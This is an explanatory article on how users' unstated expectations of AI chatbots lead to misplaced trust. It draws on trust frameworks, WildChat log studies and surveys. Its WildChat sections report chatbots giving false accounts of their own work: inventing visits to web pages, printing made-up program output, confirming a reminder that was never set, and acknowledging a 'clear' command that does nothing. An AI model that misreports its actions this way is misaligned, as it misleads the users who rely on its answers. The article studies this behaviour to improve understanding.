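# Mismatch between what users expect of AI systems and what the systems do, as a source of misplaced trust

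## What does it mean to trust an AI system to keep an unstated contract?

Users expect things of AI systems that nobody has written down. They may expect a reference to point to something real, or a program with access to their files to touch only the one they mentioned. Researchers who study trust between people and machines describe these expectations as a contract. An *implicit contract* is what a user assumes a system does or guarantees, though nobody has said so. An *expectation mismatch* is a difference between that contract and what the system does. A user has *misplaced trust* in a system when they rely on it to keep a contract that it cannot keep.

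Take a lawyer who types into a chatbot: "find me three court cases that support this argument." She gets back three case names, each with a citation and a short summary. Without having thought about it, she has probably assumed that

- the cases exist;
- someone or something looked them up;
- the courts decided what the summaries claim they decided;
- the cases are still good law, so that no later court has overruled them.

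None of these clauses appears in her nine words. She would not need to spell them out to a human assistant, who would know that making up a case was wrong. Only the clause about looking things up concerns how the work gets done, and the lawyer cares about it mainly as a reason to believe the others were kept.

### Trust in a contract

Much of the later work on this subject builds on *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021). The paper starts from trust between people, in which one person believes another will act in her interest and accepts being vulnerable to what the other does. It applies two elements of this to AI. The first is vulnerability. The user must have something to lose, and must see both that the loss would be bad and that it could happen. The lawyer is vulnerable because a judge may punish her for citing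 a case that does not exist. The second is anticipation. People trust in order to predict how the other party will behave when the outcome is uncertain.

Under the vulnerability condition, a person trusts a system to avoid an outcome only if she sees that outcome as possible. A lawyer who has never heard that a chatbot can invent a case therefore does not, on this strict definition, trust it to avoid doing so, however heavily she relies on its answer, even though she is the person in most danger. Misplaced trust covers her case better, since it requires only that she relied on the system for something it could not deliver.

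Jacovi and colleagues work out what a user anticipates when trusting an AI system to be correct. Suppose two programs sort items into two classes, and each is right half the time. One guesses at random. The other is right more often on certain kinds of item, and an explanation shows the user which kinds, so the user can place more trust in particular answers from it. They conclude that trust in correctness is trust that the user can tell the correct cases from the incorrect ones. A lawyer might even tolerate a chatbot that invented half its citations, if the lawyer knew that the invented ones were all attributed to state trial courts.

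Users may count on an AI system for privacy and equal treatment as well as correctness. Jacovi and colleagues therefore treat all trust in AI as trust that some contract will hold, and they include the context of use in the contract. A question about a famous constitutional doctrine and a question about a county zoning rule may involve different contracts even if the lawyer phrases them alike. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, objects to modeling trust in a program on trust in a person, because a program is a tool without moral agency. He keeps the idea of contracts, however, and formally defines a contract as a distribution of inputs, a set of tasks, and a test that returns success or failure. For the lawyer, the inputs are the arguments she is likely to bring, and each of her clauses becomes a task. The test might require all three cases to pass on every clause, or it might allow an error.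 A chatbot could be reliable about whether cases exist but unreliable about whether they are still good law, and a single level of trust in it would then be wrong for at least one clause.

A system is *trustworthy to a contract* if it is able to keep that contract. This is a property of the system, while trust is an attitude of the user, and either can exist without the other. Trust is *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it, which means that the trust would change if the trustworthiness changed. Suppose the lawyer's confidence rests on having opened the last two hundred citations. If somebody made the chatbot worse, she would find bad citations and her confidence would fall. If it rests on the look of the website, it would stay where it was. (Researchers can turn this into an experiment by altering the system and measuring trust again.)

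Jacovi and colleagues divide the causes of warranted trust into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. The cause is intrinsic when the user can follow how the system reached its answer and the process matches her own idea of good method. For example, the lawyer might read a log of database searches and recognize what a careful researcher would have done. Someone who doesn't know how legal research should be done can't gain trust this way, because she has nothing to compare the log with. Extrinsic causes concern the system's outward behavior: a track record, a test result, or the word of an expert who has examined the system. Extrinsic trust is only as good as the evaluation behind it. A test on famous cases, for instance, is weak evidence of how the system handles obscure ones.

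Good results can also make people forgive a bad method. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, showed 123 people videos of a robot handling blocks. In one condition, with 21 participants, the robot took a needlessly roundabout route after the researchers had said that it should always do the job in the easiest way. The robot still finished the job, and participants' overall trust went up. This was a small sample and a toy task, but a tidy list of three cases might raise trust in the same way, because it also looks like a finished job.

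Jacovi and colleagues insist that any discussion of trust in AI make the contract explicit, because a claim about trust means little until one knows what the trust is in. They also advise developers to state which contracts their models keep. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) goes further and ties trustworthiness to explicit commitments fixed in advance, such as keeping accuracy above 90 percent. This suits a bank buying a credit-scoring model against a specification, but not the lawyer, who signed nothing that lists her four clauses and might not be able to list them herself until one of them failed. In Shen's framework, a person with a well-defined contract and samples to test it on can estimate how often a system succeeds. When the contract is underspecified, as it ordinarily is for someone using a chat window, the person has to infer the system's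 behavior from whatever related evidence is available.

### Unwarranted trust and misplaced trust

A user may trust a system for reasons that have nothing to do with whether it works. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both attractive interfaces and good models, so the two often occur together, but the interface does not make the model good. If a user trusts the model because of its interface, her trust is unwarranted, because it would survive any decline in the model. This is true even if the model happens to work and she never feels betrayed.

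| | The system keeps the contract | The system breaks the contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust is warranted** | The lawyer has opened every citation for months and would notice a decline. The three cases are real. | The same lawyer uses the same tool, and one case turns out to be invented, a rare slip. She had judged the tool correctly, and her trust now drops somewhat. |
| **Trust is unwarranted** | The lawyer trusts the chatbot because the interface looks polished. The model behind it happens to be good, and the cases are real. | The lawyer trusts the polished interface, and the model behind it is one that regularly invents cases. Her trust is misplaced as well as unwarranted. |

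Trust can be warranted even when the contract is broken, but only if a capable system fails occasionally. A system that cannot keep the contract has no trustworthiness to cause anyone's trust. How often a system can fail and still count as capable depends on the contract's wording. A single invented case breaks the contract "every case exists" but not "nearly every case exists". An implicit contract has no wording, so two users of the same tool could reasonably disagree about whether it kept the contract.

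Unwarranted trust in a system is harmless while the system works. But if the company later puts a weaker model behind the same interface, the lawyer will trust it just as much, and her trust will then be misplaced.

Other writers use these words differently. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 65 papers and collected competing definitions of "appropriate", "calibrated" and "warranted" trust. One defines warranted trust as a match between what the system can do and what the user thinks it can do, so the polished interface could produce warranted trust by luck. Mehrotra and colleagues call such a match *appropriate* trust and accept that it need not be warranted, which agrees with the table. Even Jacovi and colleagues once use "unwarranted" for the trust of a user who silently assumes a contract that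 the developer never meant to uphold. If the system cannot keep that contract, "misplaced" is the more exact word.

### What lies behind the chat window

Whether a chatbot can keep the lawyer's contract depends on parts of it that she does not see. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) outlines these parts. A large language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. Other software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that developers adjust during training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of answers. Ordinary use does not change the weights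 after that. They hold a lossy compression of the training text. This procedure does not look anything up, so the model produces a case name and a page number in the same way as any other words.

*Hallucination* is the usual term for false content that a model presents as fact. For the lawyer, the most important kind is the *fabricated citation*, a reference to a source that does not exist. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces hallucination partly to training on next-word prediction, which creates statistical pressure toward such errors, and partly to the tests developers use to compare models. A test that counts only correct answers gives no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), shows that errors would arise even if the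 training text contained no mistakes, and its analysis also applies to models that search for documents. Hallucinations had become less common by early 2026, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a release about an expert report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The clause about good law runs into a different limit, the model's *knowledge cutoff*, which is the date after which its training data contains nothing. Coverage can thin out well before then. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data for Haiku 4.5, a small model in the company's Claude family. Anthropic's technical documentation lists February 2025, the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". In September 2026, a page of that documentation, *Claude Fable 5.1*,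 listed Haiku 4.5 beside a larger model with a cutoff of June 2026. If a court overruled one of the lawyer's cases in the spring of 2026, the ruling could be in the larger model's training data but could not be in Haiku 4.5's. Anthropic lists June 2026 for all four models in its newest generation, so the gap between models has closed for people who use those.

Developers can work around both limits by adding software around the model. In *retrieval*, the software fetches documents when the user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. More generally, a model can use *tools* by writing text in a set format, which the software treats as a command to search, run code or change a file. An *agent* is a model that takes actions with tools, usually in a loop where the result of each action is added to the model's input. Products may also store a user's details outside the model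 and insert them into later conversations. These additions can matter as much as the model. Lin cites a test called FreshQA, on which retrieval raised the factual accuracy of GPT-4, a model from 2023, by 32.6 to 49.0 percent.

Two products with the same chat window can differ in all of these respects, and so can one product at different times. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, its chatbot ChatGPT "may" search the web when a question would benefit from current information. Whether it can depends on usage limits and, in a workplace account, on the administrator. OpenAI warns there that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and advises users to open each source, check that it supports the answer and look at its date. In effect, this makes the lawyer responsible for two clauses of the contract she expected the system to keep. In some workplace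 accounts, ChatGPT searches stored copies of web pages instead of the live web, and OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* notes that users may see no separate sign of this. The model can change too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, subscribers on two of the paid plans could send 160 messages in three hours before their chats switched to a "mini" version.

### Two errors about the contract

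People deal with this hidden variety by using a *mental model*, a working idea of how a system operates and what it can do. Lin uses the related term "folk theory" for an informal explanation that guides how people act toward a technology, and stresses that experts hold folk theories too. Both are always simpler than the systems they describe. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives the example of undergraduates who think of the internet as one large store of information, with no sense of the infrastructure underneath. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that in studies of decisions made with AI help, people with more accurate mental models got better outcomes. It also notes that users of one AI assistant for finding information commonly expected it to follow fixed rules or look things up in a database. A lawyer who thinks an assistant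 searches a database will make "the cases exist" part of her implicit contract without noticing, because a database returns only records it holds.

A mental model can fail in two ways, and a formula from Zahedi and colleagues helps to separate them. They treat the user as unsure which of several possible systems she is dealing with. Her confidence that the contract will hold is then a weighted sum over those systems:

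P(contract kept) = Σ P(contract kept | system) × P(system)

Suppose the lawyer is 90 percent sure that the chatbot searches a database of case law, and believes that a search yields three real cases 95 percent of the time. She sees a 10 percent chance that it writes from its training alone, in which case she thinks it would succeed 60 percent of the time. Her confidence that she will get three real cases is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.92. Zahedi and colleagues call trust appropriate when this number equals the real likelihood that the system will keep the contract.

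Now suppose that search is off. The lawyer was wrong about which contract was in force, because she thought the product was doing a look-up when it was not. Even by her own estimate, the right figure was 0.6. A visible notice that search is off would correct her, but statistics about search accuracy would not.

Alternatively, search is on and she knows it, but answers based on a search contain three real cases only 80 percent of the time. She is then right about the contract and wrong about how reliably the system keeps it. A "searched the web" label won't help her and may make matters worse, because she needs the error rate. The sum in Zahedi and colleagues' framework accounts for each mistake separately, although they do not draw the distinction in these terms and take the contract to come from the user's own idea of how the task should go. The mistakes can also offset each other. A user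 who is too sure that search is on and too pessimistic about what a search achieves may arrive at the right number by accident.

Some people make neither mistake and rely on the system anyway. In Zahedi and colleagues' model, a user accepts an answer when, given her confidence in it, accepting it has a higher expected value than rejecting it, which has a negative value. Suppose that for the lawyer a good answer is worth 10, a bad one −50, and having no answer −5. She should accept only if her confidence is above 0.75. If a deadline that evening lowers the value of having no answer to −20, the threshold falls to 0.5. A lawyer who correctly puts the chance that the answer is good at 0.6 would then reject it in a quiet week but file it on the evening of the deadline, with the same mental model both times. The model leaves out a third option, which is to open the cases and read them. She fails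 by not checking, and by Jacovi and colleagues' definition she may not trust the chatbot at all, since she doubts that it can keep the contract. The court's file would show no difference between her and a colleague who believed that the chatbot had searched a database, but a better explanation of how chatbots work could have helped only the colleague.

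## What do users assume that chatbots do?

Researchers use surveys and interviews to learn how people think chatbots work in general. They find narrower assumptions in chat logs, because some requests make sense only if the chatbot has a particular ability.

In a survey of Americans by the Searchlight Institute, 45 percent reportedly thought a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. A language model does neither, but someone who thinks it does one or the other has a reason to believe that any court cases cited in an answer exist.

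People also overrate their understanding of AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, 59 percent of whom said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents got 48 percent right on average, roughly what they would get by guessing at random. Among people who use AI every day, 82 percent said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49 percent. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the report, concludes that use seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. However, the survey compared daily users with other people, and some daily users may have been confident before they started using AI.

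### Requests that the chatbot could not carry out

The fullest evidence from chat logs comes from *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, by Gabrielle O'Brien and colleagues. They used WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with a chatbot that was free to people who agreed to share their transcripts. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models with almost nothing added. It could not search the web, receive files, run code, produce images or keep anything from one conversation to the next, so a user who asked it to open a link was asking for something it could not do.

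In a first, small study, two of the researchers each read 250 randomly chosen conversations about Python programming. They ended up with 50 conversations in which at least two annotators saw a possible misconception. Three colleagues then labeled 29 of these afresh. Their agreement with the existing labels was weak, between 0.43 and 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers generally take 0.8 as strong agreement. The scores were also generous, because one label in common counted as agreement.

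Everyday language caused some of the trouble. The researchers put 14 conversations under "dynamic analysis", a category for requests such as "Remove all errors from this program." Taken literally, this request requires running the program, but a programmer might well type it to a chatbot they know can only read code.

In a much larger version of the study in October 2026, O'Brien and colleagues dropped this category and two others and kept eight that leave clearer traces. A language model screened 11,429 conversations and flagged 754. The researchers checked all 754 by hand and found at least one possible misconception in 450. The table lists seven of the eight categories. The eighth is the assumption that the chatbot can access the user's computer, as when someone asked it to copy code to the clipboard.

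| What the request took for granted | Conversations in the first study (of 50) | Conversations in the larger study (of 450) |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot can open a link or read a website | 20 | 221 |
| It can evaluate algebra | 7 | 85 |
| It can run a program | 4 | 84 |
| It can produce a picture or plot | 3 | 62 |
| It remembers an earlier conversation | 4 | 8 |
| It knows the latest version of a software library | 1 | 6 |
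| Typing "clear" resets the conversation | 1 | 5 |

These counts are minimums because one stage of the screening discarded about half of its candidates before any person saw them. The 450 conversations, about 4 percent of those screened, are also not a guide to the public at large, since WildChat's creators think most of its users work in or around information technology. The ranking may partly reflect how easy each assumption is to spot in a transcript. A web address is easy to notice, but a user who wrongly believes that the chatbot remembers last week's conversations may never mention them.

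A request for something a chatbot can't do also doesn't prove that the user believes it can. One user asked for a program to predict which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic, and included a link to the data. The user may have expected the chatbot to open the link. But the dataset is a famous one for practice and was very likely in the model's training text, so the link could have been there just to identify it. Other people paste in homework instructions that somebody else wrote, or try impossible requests to see what happens. O'Brien and colleagues therefore count requests that presuppose a missing ability, and treat the user's belief in that ability as an inference. The inference is stronger when a user insists. One person who received a Python script instead of a picture told the chatbot to "directly draw a plot in this chat window".

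Transcripts are also limited as evidence of misplaced trust, because they seldom show what the user did with the answer. A user who asks a chatbot to read a web page it cannot open, and then reads the page himself, has misjudged what the chatbot can do but has not relied on its answer.

### Looking things up

In interviews, people tend to describe chatbots in terms of search. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) summarizes a study by Brachman and colleagues in which 24 employees of a large technology company used an agentic chatbot to find information. Seventeen talked about its search capabilities, and nine mentioned language models or similar concepts. Many judged an answer by simple features such as its length instead of the credibility of its sources, and they were often highly confident in wrong answers. Sixteen wanted more detail about the system's logic, but only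 11 of those opened the details it offered.

Users who think of a chatbot as a search engine can be roughly right. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, studied Copilot, the chatbot that Microsoft built into its Edge browser. Twenty people from a London university, all new to Copilot but used to other chatbots or voice assistants, thought aloud while they used it to research a cooking ingredient and plan a weekend outing. Most commonly they saw Copilot as a search engine that summarizes what it finds, and it does base its answers on results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The lines it displayed while it worked, such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho", were also a hint.

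Participants mostly thought that Copilot chose its information by popularity, but they defined popularity differently. One meant the top five results of a Google search, and another meant the pages with the most clicks. A third thought that Copilot picks the claim that occurs most often across its sources. Many also believed that the same question would get the same answer later if the sources had not changed. This would make sense for a summary of fixed search results, but it overlooks that software picks each token from the model's probabilities, which can produce a different answer from the same sources.

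Participants then concluded more from the search than it could support. If an answer had citations, they generally took it to be credible and felt no need to open them. One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and pointed to a link she thought was reliable because it seemed to come from Britain's National Health Service. She didn't notice that the page advertised training in how to talk to people in distress, with "sage and thyme" as a mnemonic, until the interviewer asked what it was about. She still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical, though the link now made her wonder.

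An accurate belief about how a product works can still lead to a mismatched expectation. The participant was right that Copilot had searched, but wrongly assumed that the page it linked to supported the answer. Seymour and colleagues point out that a model that can make a mistake in its text can make the same kind of mistake in a citation. When participants wanted to check something important, they often turned to a search engine, which is better than not checking but may lead them back to the pages that Copilot used.

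CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study of people who use chatbots to follow the news and find other information, also found that linked sources reassured people. Interviewees tended to verify an answer when it contradicted what they already assumed or when the stakes were high. A lawyer with the same habits would check an invented case that supports her argument only if she remembered that she would bear the consequences of citing it. Interviewees kept using chatbots after getting wrong or outdated answers. That may be reasonable, since a tool that sometimes errs can still be worth using, but it suggests that a bad answer alone won't correct someone's idea of where answers come from.

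### Running code

Users have better reason to use a program if they think the chatbot has run it than if they think the chatbot has only written it. In one WildChat conversation, a user pasted in a homework exercise that told students to click "Run" and see what went wrong. The chatbot explained why the program "is not running", and the user asked whether the chatbot had called the function to make it run. The chatbot could not have done so. Its explanation was based only on the program's text, but it read as if the chatbot had just watched the program fail.

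In several conversations, the chatbot went further and supplied a program followed by a block labeled as its output, although nothing had run. Such a block can be correct, because a model can usually work out the result of a few lines of simple code from the text. Someone who tests the chatbot on small sums will therefore get the right answers. O'Brien and colleagues observe that these easy cases are the least informative about how the chatbot arrives at a result. They seem to confirm the user's belief that the chatbot runs code, but they are not evidence that it can give the correct output of a longer program that has to be run.

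Some users may have known well that the chatbot couldn't produce their computers' error messages itself. People who were debugging often pasted those messages in, which they would have had less reason to do if they thought the chatbot could produce them.

### Remembering, forgetting and learning

Some users wrongly assume that a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, and others that they can tell it to forget. In WildChat, one user explained that their laptop had just died during an earlier conversation about physics, and the chatbot offered to continue that conversation, though it had no record of it. Five others tried to make the chatbot forget, usually by typing "clear". In its replies, the chatbot told none of them that no such command existed, and it began one reply with "Understood!" All five users carried on, generally with a new task. Either they had noticed that nothing happened,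 or they thought the chatbot had forgotten.

Users can underestimate how long a chatbot retains what they tell it. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves facts from a user's conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones. A substantial group believed that memory lasts only for a single chat. Others thought that the company builds what they type into the model by training it on their conversations. Some described something like the real mechanism, in which the system extracts the important points and stores them separately. Many said they did not know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

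*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations, cites earlier research in which most users assumed that sensitive details stay within the chat where they disclosed them. Users who expected each chat to be forgotten would have been right about the WildChat chatbot, but with ChatGPT's memory switched on, the same belief could lead them to reveal more than they intended.

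Lin explains this confusion by separating three places where a system can hold information: the model's weights, which ordinary use does not change; its current input, which contains the conversation so far, up to a limited length; and the logs, profiles or documents that the product keeps outside the model. The slogans "it learns from my chats" and "it remembers nothing" are each partly accurate. Lin would ask where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it, rather than whether the model remembers.

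The same division applies to the assumption that a chatbot learns from correction. Suppose a lawyer tells a chatbot that a higher court has overruled a case it cited. The correction stays in the model's input for the rest of that chat, and the chatbot will probably take it into account. A new chat will include the correction only if the product saved it. A colleague using his own account won't benefit unless the company later trains a model on logs that include her message. She may think she has fixed the error because it looked fixed within the one chat. A participant in the study by Seymour and colleagues imagined Copilot learning on a larger scale, by teaching itself from other people's reactions to its answers.

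When a chatbot passes a request to other services, users must also form some idea of where their information goes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 people go through the steps of booking a New York hotel with two chatbots, using invented personal details. Google's Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used a plugin from the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew diagrams of how they thought their information had traveled. The drawings fell into four groups according to the role they gave the chatbot. In one group, the chatbot stood for the company that made it.

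Participants trusted the arrangement that involved separate companies more than the Google arrangement, although people usually trust a company's own services more than those of outsiders. They had complicated mental models of the Google arrangement and simple, consistent ones of the other. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher trust to the simpler mental model. If they are right, the trust is poorly grounded, because a simple mental model does not mean that fewer companies receive the data. However, the study used prepared prompts and showed participants a screenshot of a successful booking because the real systems were too unreliable, so it did not test whether trust would survive a failure.

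### Working after the chat and keeping to a source

Some users make requests that assume the chatbot will keep working after they leave. A WildChat user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the chatbot said it had set one for 2 p.m., a time the user had not mentioned. It had no timer and no way to contact anyone, so no reminder would come. One conversation can't show how many people expect this, but the mistake could cause harm, because a person who thinks a reminder is set has no reason to set another.

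Users may also assume that a chatbot keeps to the material they point it to. In the first WildChat study, two conversations contained instructions to use only certain sources. Another user asked the chatbot to show the contents of a log file, giving a file path that was a placeholder from the chatbot's own sample code. At first the chatbot replied that there was no such file. After further requests, it produced "example" contents, a program to read the file, and the program's supposed output.

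People who upload a real document to a current chatbot are in a better position, since some or all of the text does enter the model's input. This makes accurate statements more likely, but the model can still add something that the document never mentions. Users may wrongly conclude that the answer can contain only what is in the document. A lawyer who uploads a judgment and asks for the key quotations would still need to check that each one appears in the text.

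### How the chatbot's replies affect the assumption

A mistaken request does little damage if the chatbot points out the mistake, but in WildChat it often did not. O'Brien and colleagues searched the 450 conversations for explicit statements of inability, such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access to", and found them in 138 (30.7 percent). The search misses subtler corrections, such as a warning about the model's knowledge cutoff. Some replies substituted a different task, such as giving a script for making a plot when the user had asked for the plot itself. Others were fabrications, including descriptions of visits to web pages. In one conversation about files on Google Drive, the chatbot asked the user to attach them. When the user asked how, it replied that it could not receive files.

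The chatbot refused most often when the task was hardest to fake. It refused in 62.9 percent of the conversations about pictures and other non-text output, but in only 25.3 percent of those about internet access. A plausible summary of a web page is easy to make up, but a picture is difficult to fake in plain text. The way the researchers chose conversations somewhat exaggerates the difference. For pictures, algebra and running code, they left out users who seemed content to receive a program, which removed many conversations where the chatbot had not refused.

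The researchers also checked whether people repeated the same kind of request, using scrambled internet addresses as a rough stand-in for individuals. Of the 144 addresses that sent a request needing internet access, 26 did so in at least two conversations, and those 26 accounted for nearly half of all conversations with such requests. The 62 conversations about non-text output came from 62 different addresses. One explanation is that people learn what the chatbot can't do when it fails visibly, but not when it produces a plausible fake. However, people who saw it fail may simply have stopped using it, which would produce the same pattern, and the logs aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

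Even an obvious failure may not correct the belief that caused it. One user asked for code that would work with the new version of a software library, ran into errors, and eventually realized that the chatbot's knowledge of the library was out of date. The user then gave it a link to the official documentation, which was a sensible way to supply the missing information, but the chatbot could not open links.

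### The same belief about different products

Several of the requests in O'Brien and colleagues' data would be reasonable today because many assistants can now search the web, run code and remember earlier chats. OpenAI added a tool for running Python to ChatGPT in 2023, at first as an option for paying subscribers and later as a default feature. For a while, the belief that ChatGPT could run code was true for subscribers who had switched the tool on and false for other users. A list of misconceptions therefore needs to specify the product, the date and sometimes the subscription for each entry.

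Institutions can also be slow to adjust. As of April 2026, the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science warned authors in their policies that some models can use only material published before a certain date. Lin objects that this treats the training cutoff as the limit of the whole product, when a product with retrieval can draw on newer material. An editor who relied on such a policy might expect too little of the product, distrust a current answer for the wrong reason, and overlook the more useful question of whether anyone had checked the answer against its sources.

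As chatbots gain features such as web search, users' mistakes shift from what a chatbot can do to what it did on a particular occasion. In 2023 a user of the WildChat chatbot was wrong to think that it could search the web. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT now is right to think that it can, but it may answer some of her questions from a search and others from the model's weights alone. She might wrongly assume that the cases in a particular answer came from a search. Teaching her what chatbots can do in general would not correct this mistake and could encourage it, because she would learn, correctly, that ChatGPT searches the web.

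## How do people guess what a model can do from what they have seen?

A lawyer who knows that her chatbot can search the web still has to judge how well it will answer her next question. She can't test it on everything, so she extrapolates from answers she has seen. If it correctly explained a famous constitutional doctrine last week, she may expect it to handle a county zoning rule today. Two research groups have measured how people make such guesses, and both found that people guess in ways that would work better for predicting a human helper than a language model.

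### When users choose the questions

Developers usually compare models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. Users ask whatever they think a model can answer, so how well it serves them depends partly on their guesses. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write a model's performance in use as

performance = Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

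Here x is a question, f is the model and f(x) is the model's answer. t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. h(x|f) is the fraction of the questions people give this model that are x, and the sum runs over every possible question. These fractions depend on f because people ask different things of different models, whereas on a benchmark they are the same for every model.

As a result, a better model can score lower. Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models:

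| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | right | wrong | wrong |
| **Model 2** | right | wrong | right |

Suppose the user of model 1 works out that it can only do arithmetic and asks it nothing else. All of its answers are right, so its performance is 1. The user of model 2 sees it solve problems in multivariable calculus, which students normally learn after single-variable calculus, and concludes that it can do arithmetic and both kinds of calculus. In fact, it can't do single-variable calculus. If he asks it equal numbers of questions on each subject, its performance is ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1, or two thirds, because he misplaced his trust in it for one of the three.

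He may still be better off than the user of model 1. If they each ask one question of each kind, he gets two right answers and a wrong one, while she gets one right answer and has to look elsewhere for the other two. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one does harm c, model 2 is worth 2 − c to him and model 1 is worth 1 to her. Model 2 is therefore the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. This is likely for a lawyer who submits the answers to a judge, but not for someone who wants ideas for dinner.

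Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one correctly answers every question the other does, provided that neither is always right or always wrong. The proof uses hypothetical users who ask the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. How often reversals happen in practice depends on what real users infer from the answers they see.

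### What people infer from one answer

The *human generalization function* is the rule people use to predict, from one answer they have seen, how well a model will answer other questions. Vafa and colleagues write it as b(x|x′, f), a person's belief, after seeing model f's answer to question x′, that the model will answer a different question x correctly.

To measure this, researchers asked people recruited online to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. Each person then saw how the model had responded to another question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and covered topics such as law, chemistry and logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 of these judgments.

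When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimates. People learn little about a model's arithmetic, for example, from its correct answer about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and weighted later rounds of the survey toward those pairs. This gave them more changes to analyze, but the data can't show how often people generalize in everyday use.

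BERT predicted fairly well whether people would change their estimates, with an AUC of 0.81 on 492 question pairs left out of its training data. The AUC is the probability that a program ranks a random pair that changed beliefs above a random pair that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. A simple formula that used only whether the first answer was correct scored 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. The content of the questions therefore matters, and people respond to it in similar ways.

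Wrong answers appear to change people's beliefs about a model more often than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted that a belief would change with an average probability of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Vafa and colleagues report the same pattern in the survey responses. This difference often makes sense. For example, correctly answering a basic question about color is almost no evidence that a model can do advanced chemistry, but if it gets that question wrong, people understandably doubt its chemistry too.

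Some respondents' explanations show how much their reasoning depends on their mental models. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know". Another thought the model had a database of questions it had already answered, which is close to what many Americans told the Searchlight Institute. A third assumed the model would do badly on questions people could answer by searching online.

### Do better models mislead people more?

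Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the real performance of eight models. They did not survey people about each model and used BERT to estimate what people would believe. Their score for a question is

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and b is people's estimated confidence in the answer. A model earns credit when people are confident about answers that are right and doubtful about answers that are wrong. The number α sets how much the wrong answers count. Vafa and colleagues link it to a user who hands over a question only if his confidence is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50 percent and α = 99 to a threshold of 99 percent. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the eight models.

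| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B), a small open model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50 percent threshold and the worst at 99 percent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, and that when mistakes have serious consequences, large models can do worse than small ones on the questions people choose to give them.

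The evidence for this conclusion is thin. At the 99 percent threshold, the eight scores range only from 0.379 to 0.392. They come from a sample of 500 question pairs, and the researchers give no margins of error. GPT-4 came last at that threshold, but it was still first at 90 percent and tied for fifth at 95 percent. A second scoring method also put it last at 99 percent, but first at 95 percent.

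The 99 percent column probably doesn't describe a cautious user either. When wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 therefore means that people would be about 62 percent confident, on average, about those questions, compared with about 61 percent for Alpaca. A user who insisted on 99 percent confidence would presumably not hand over a question at either level.

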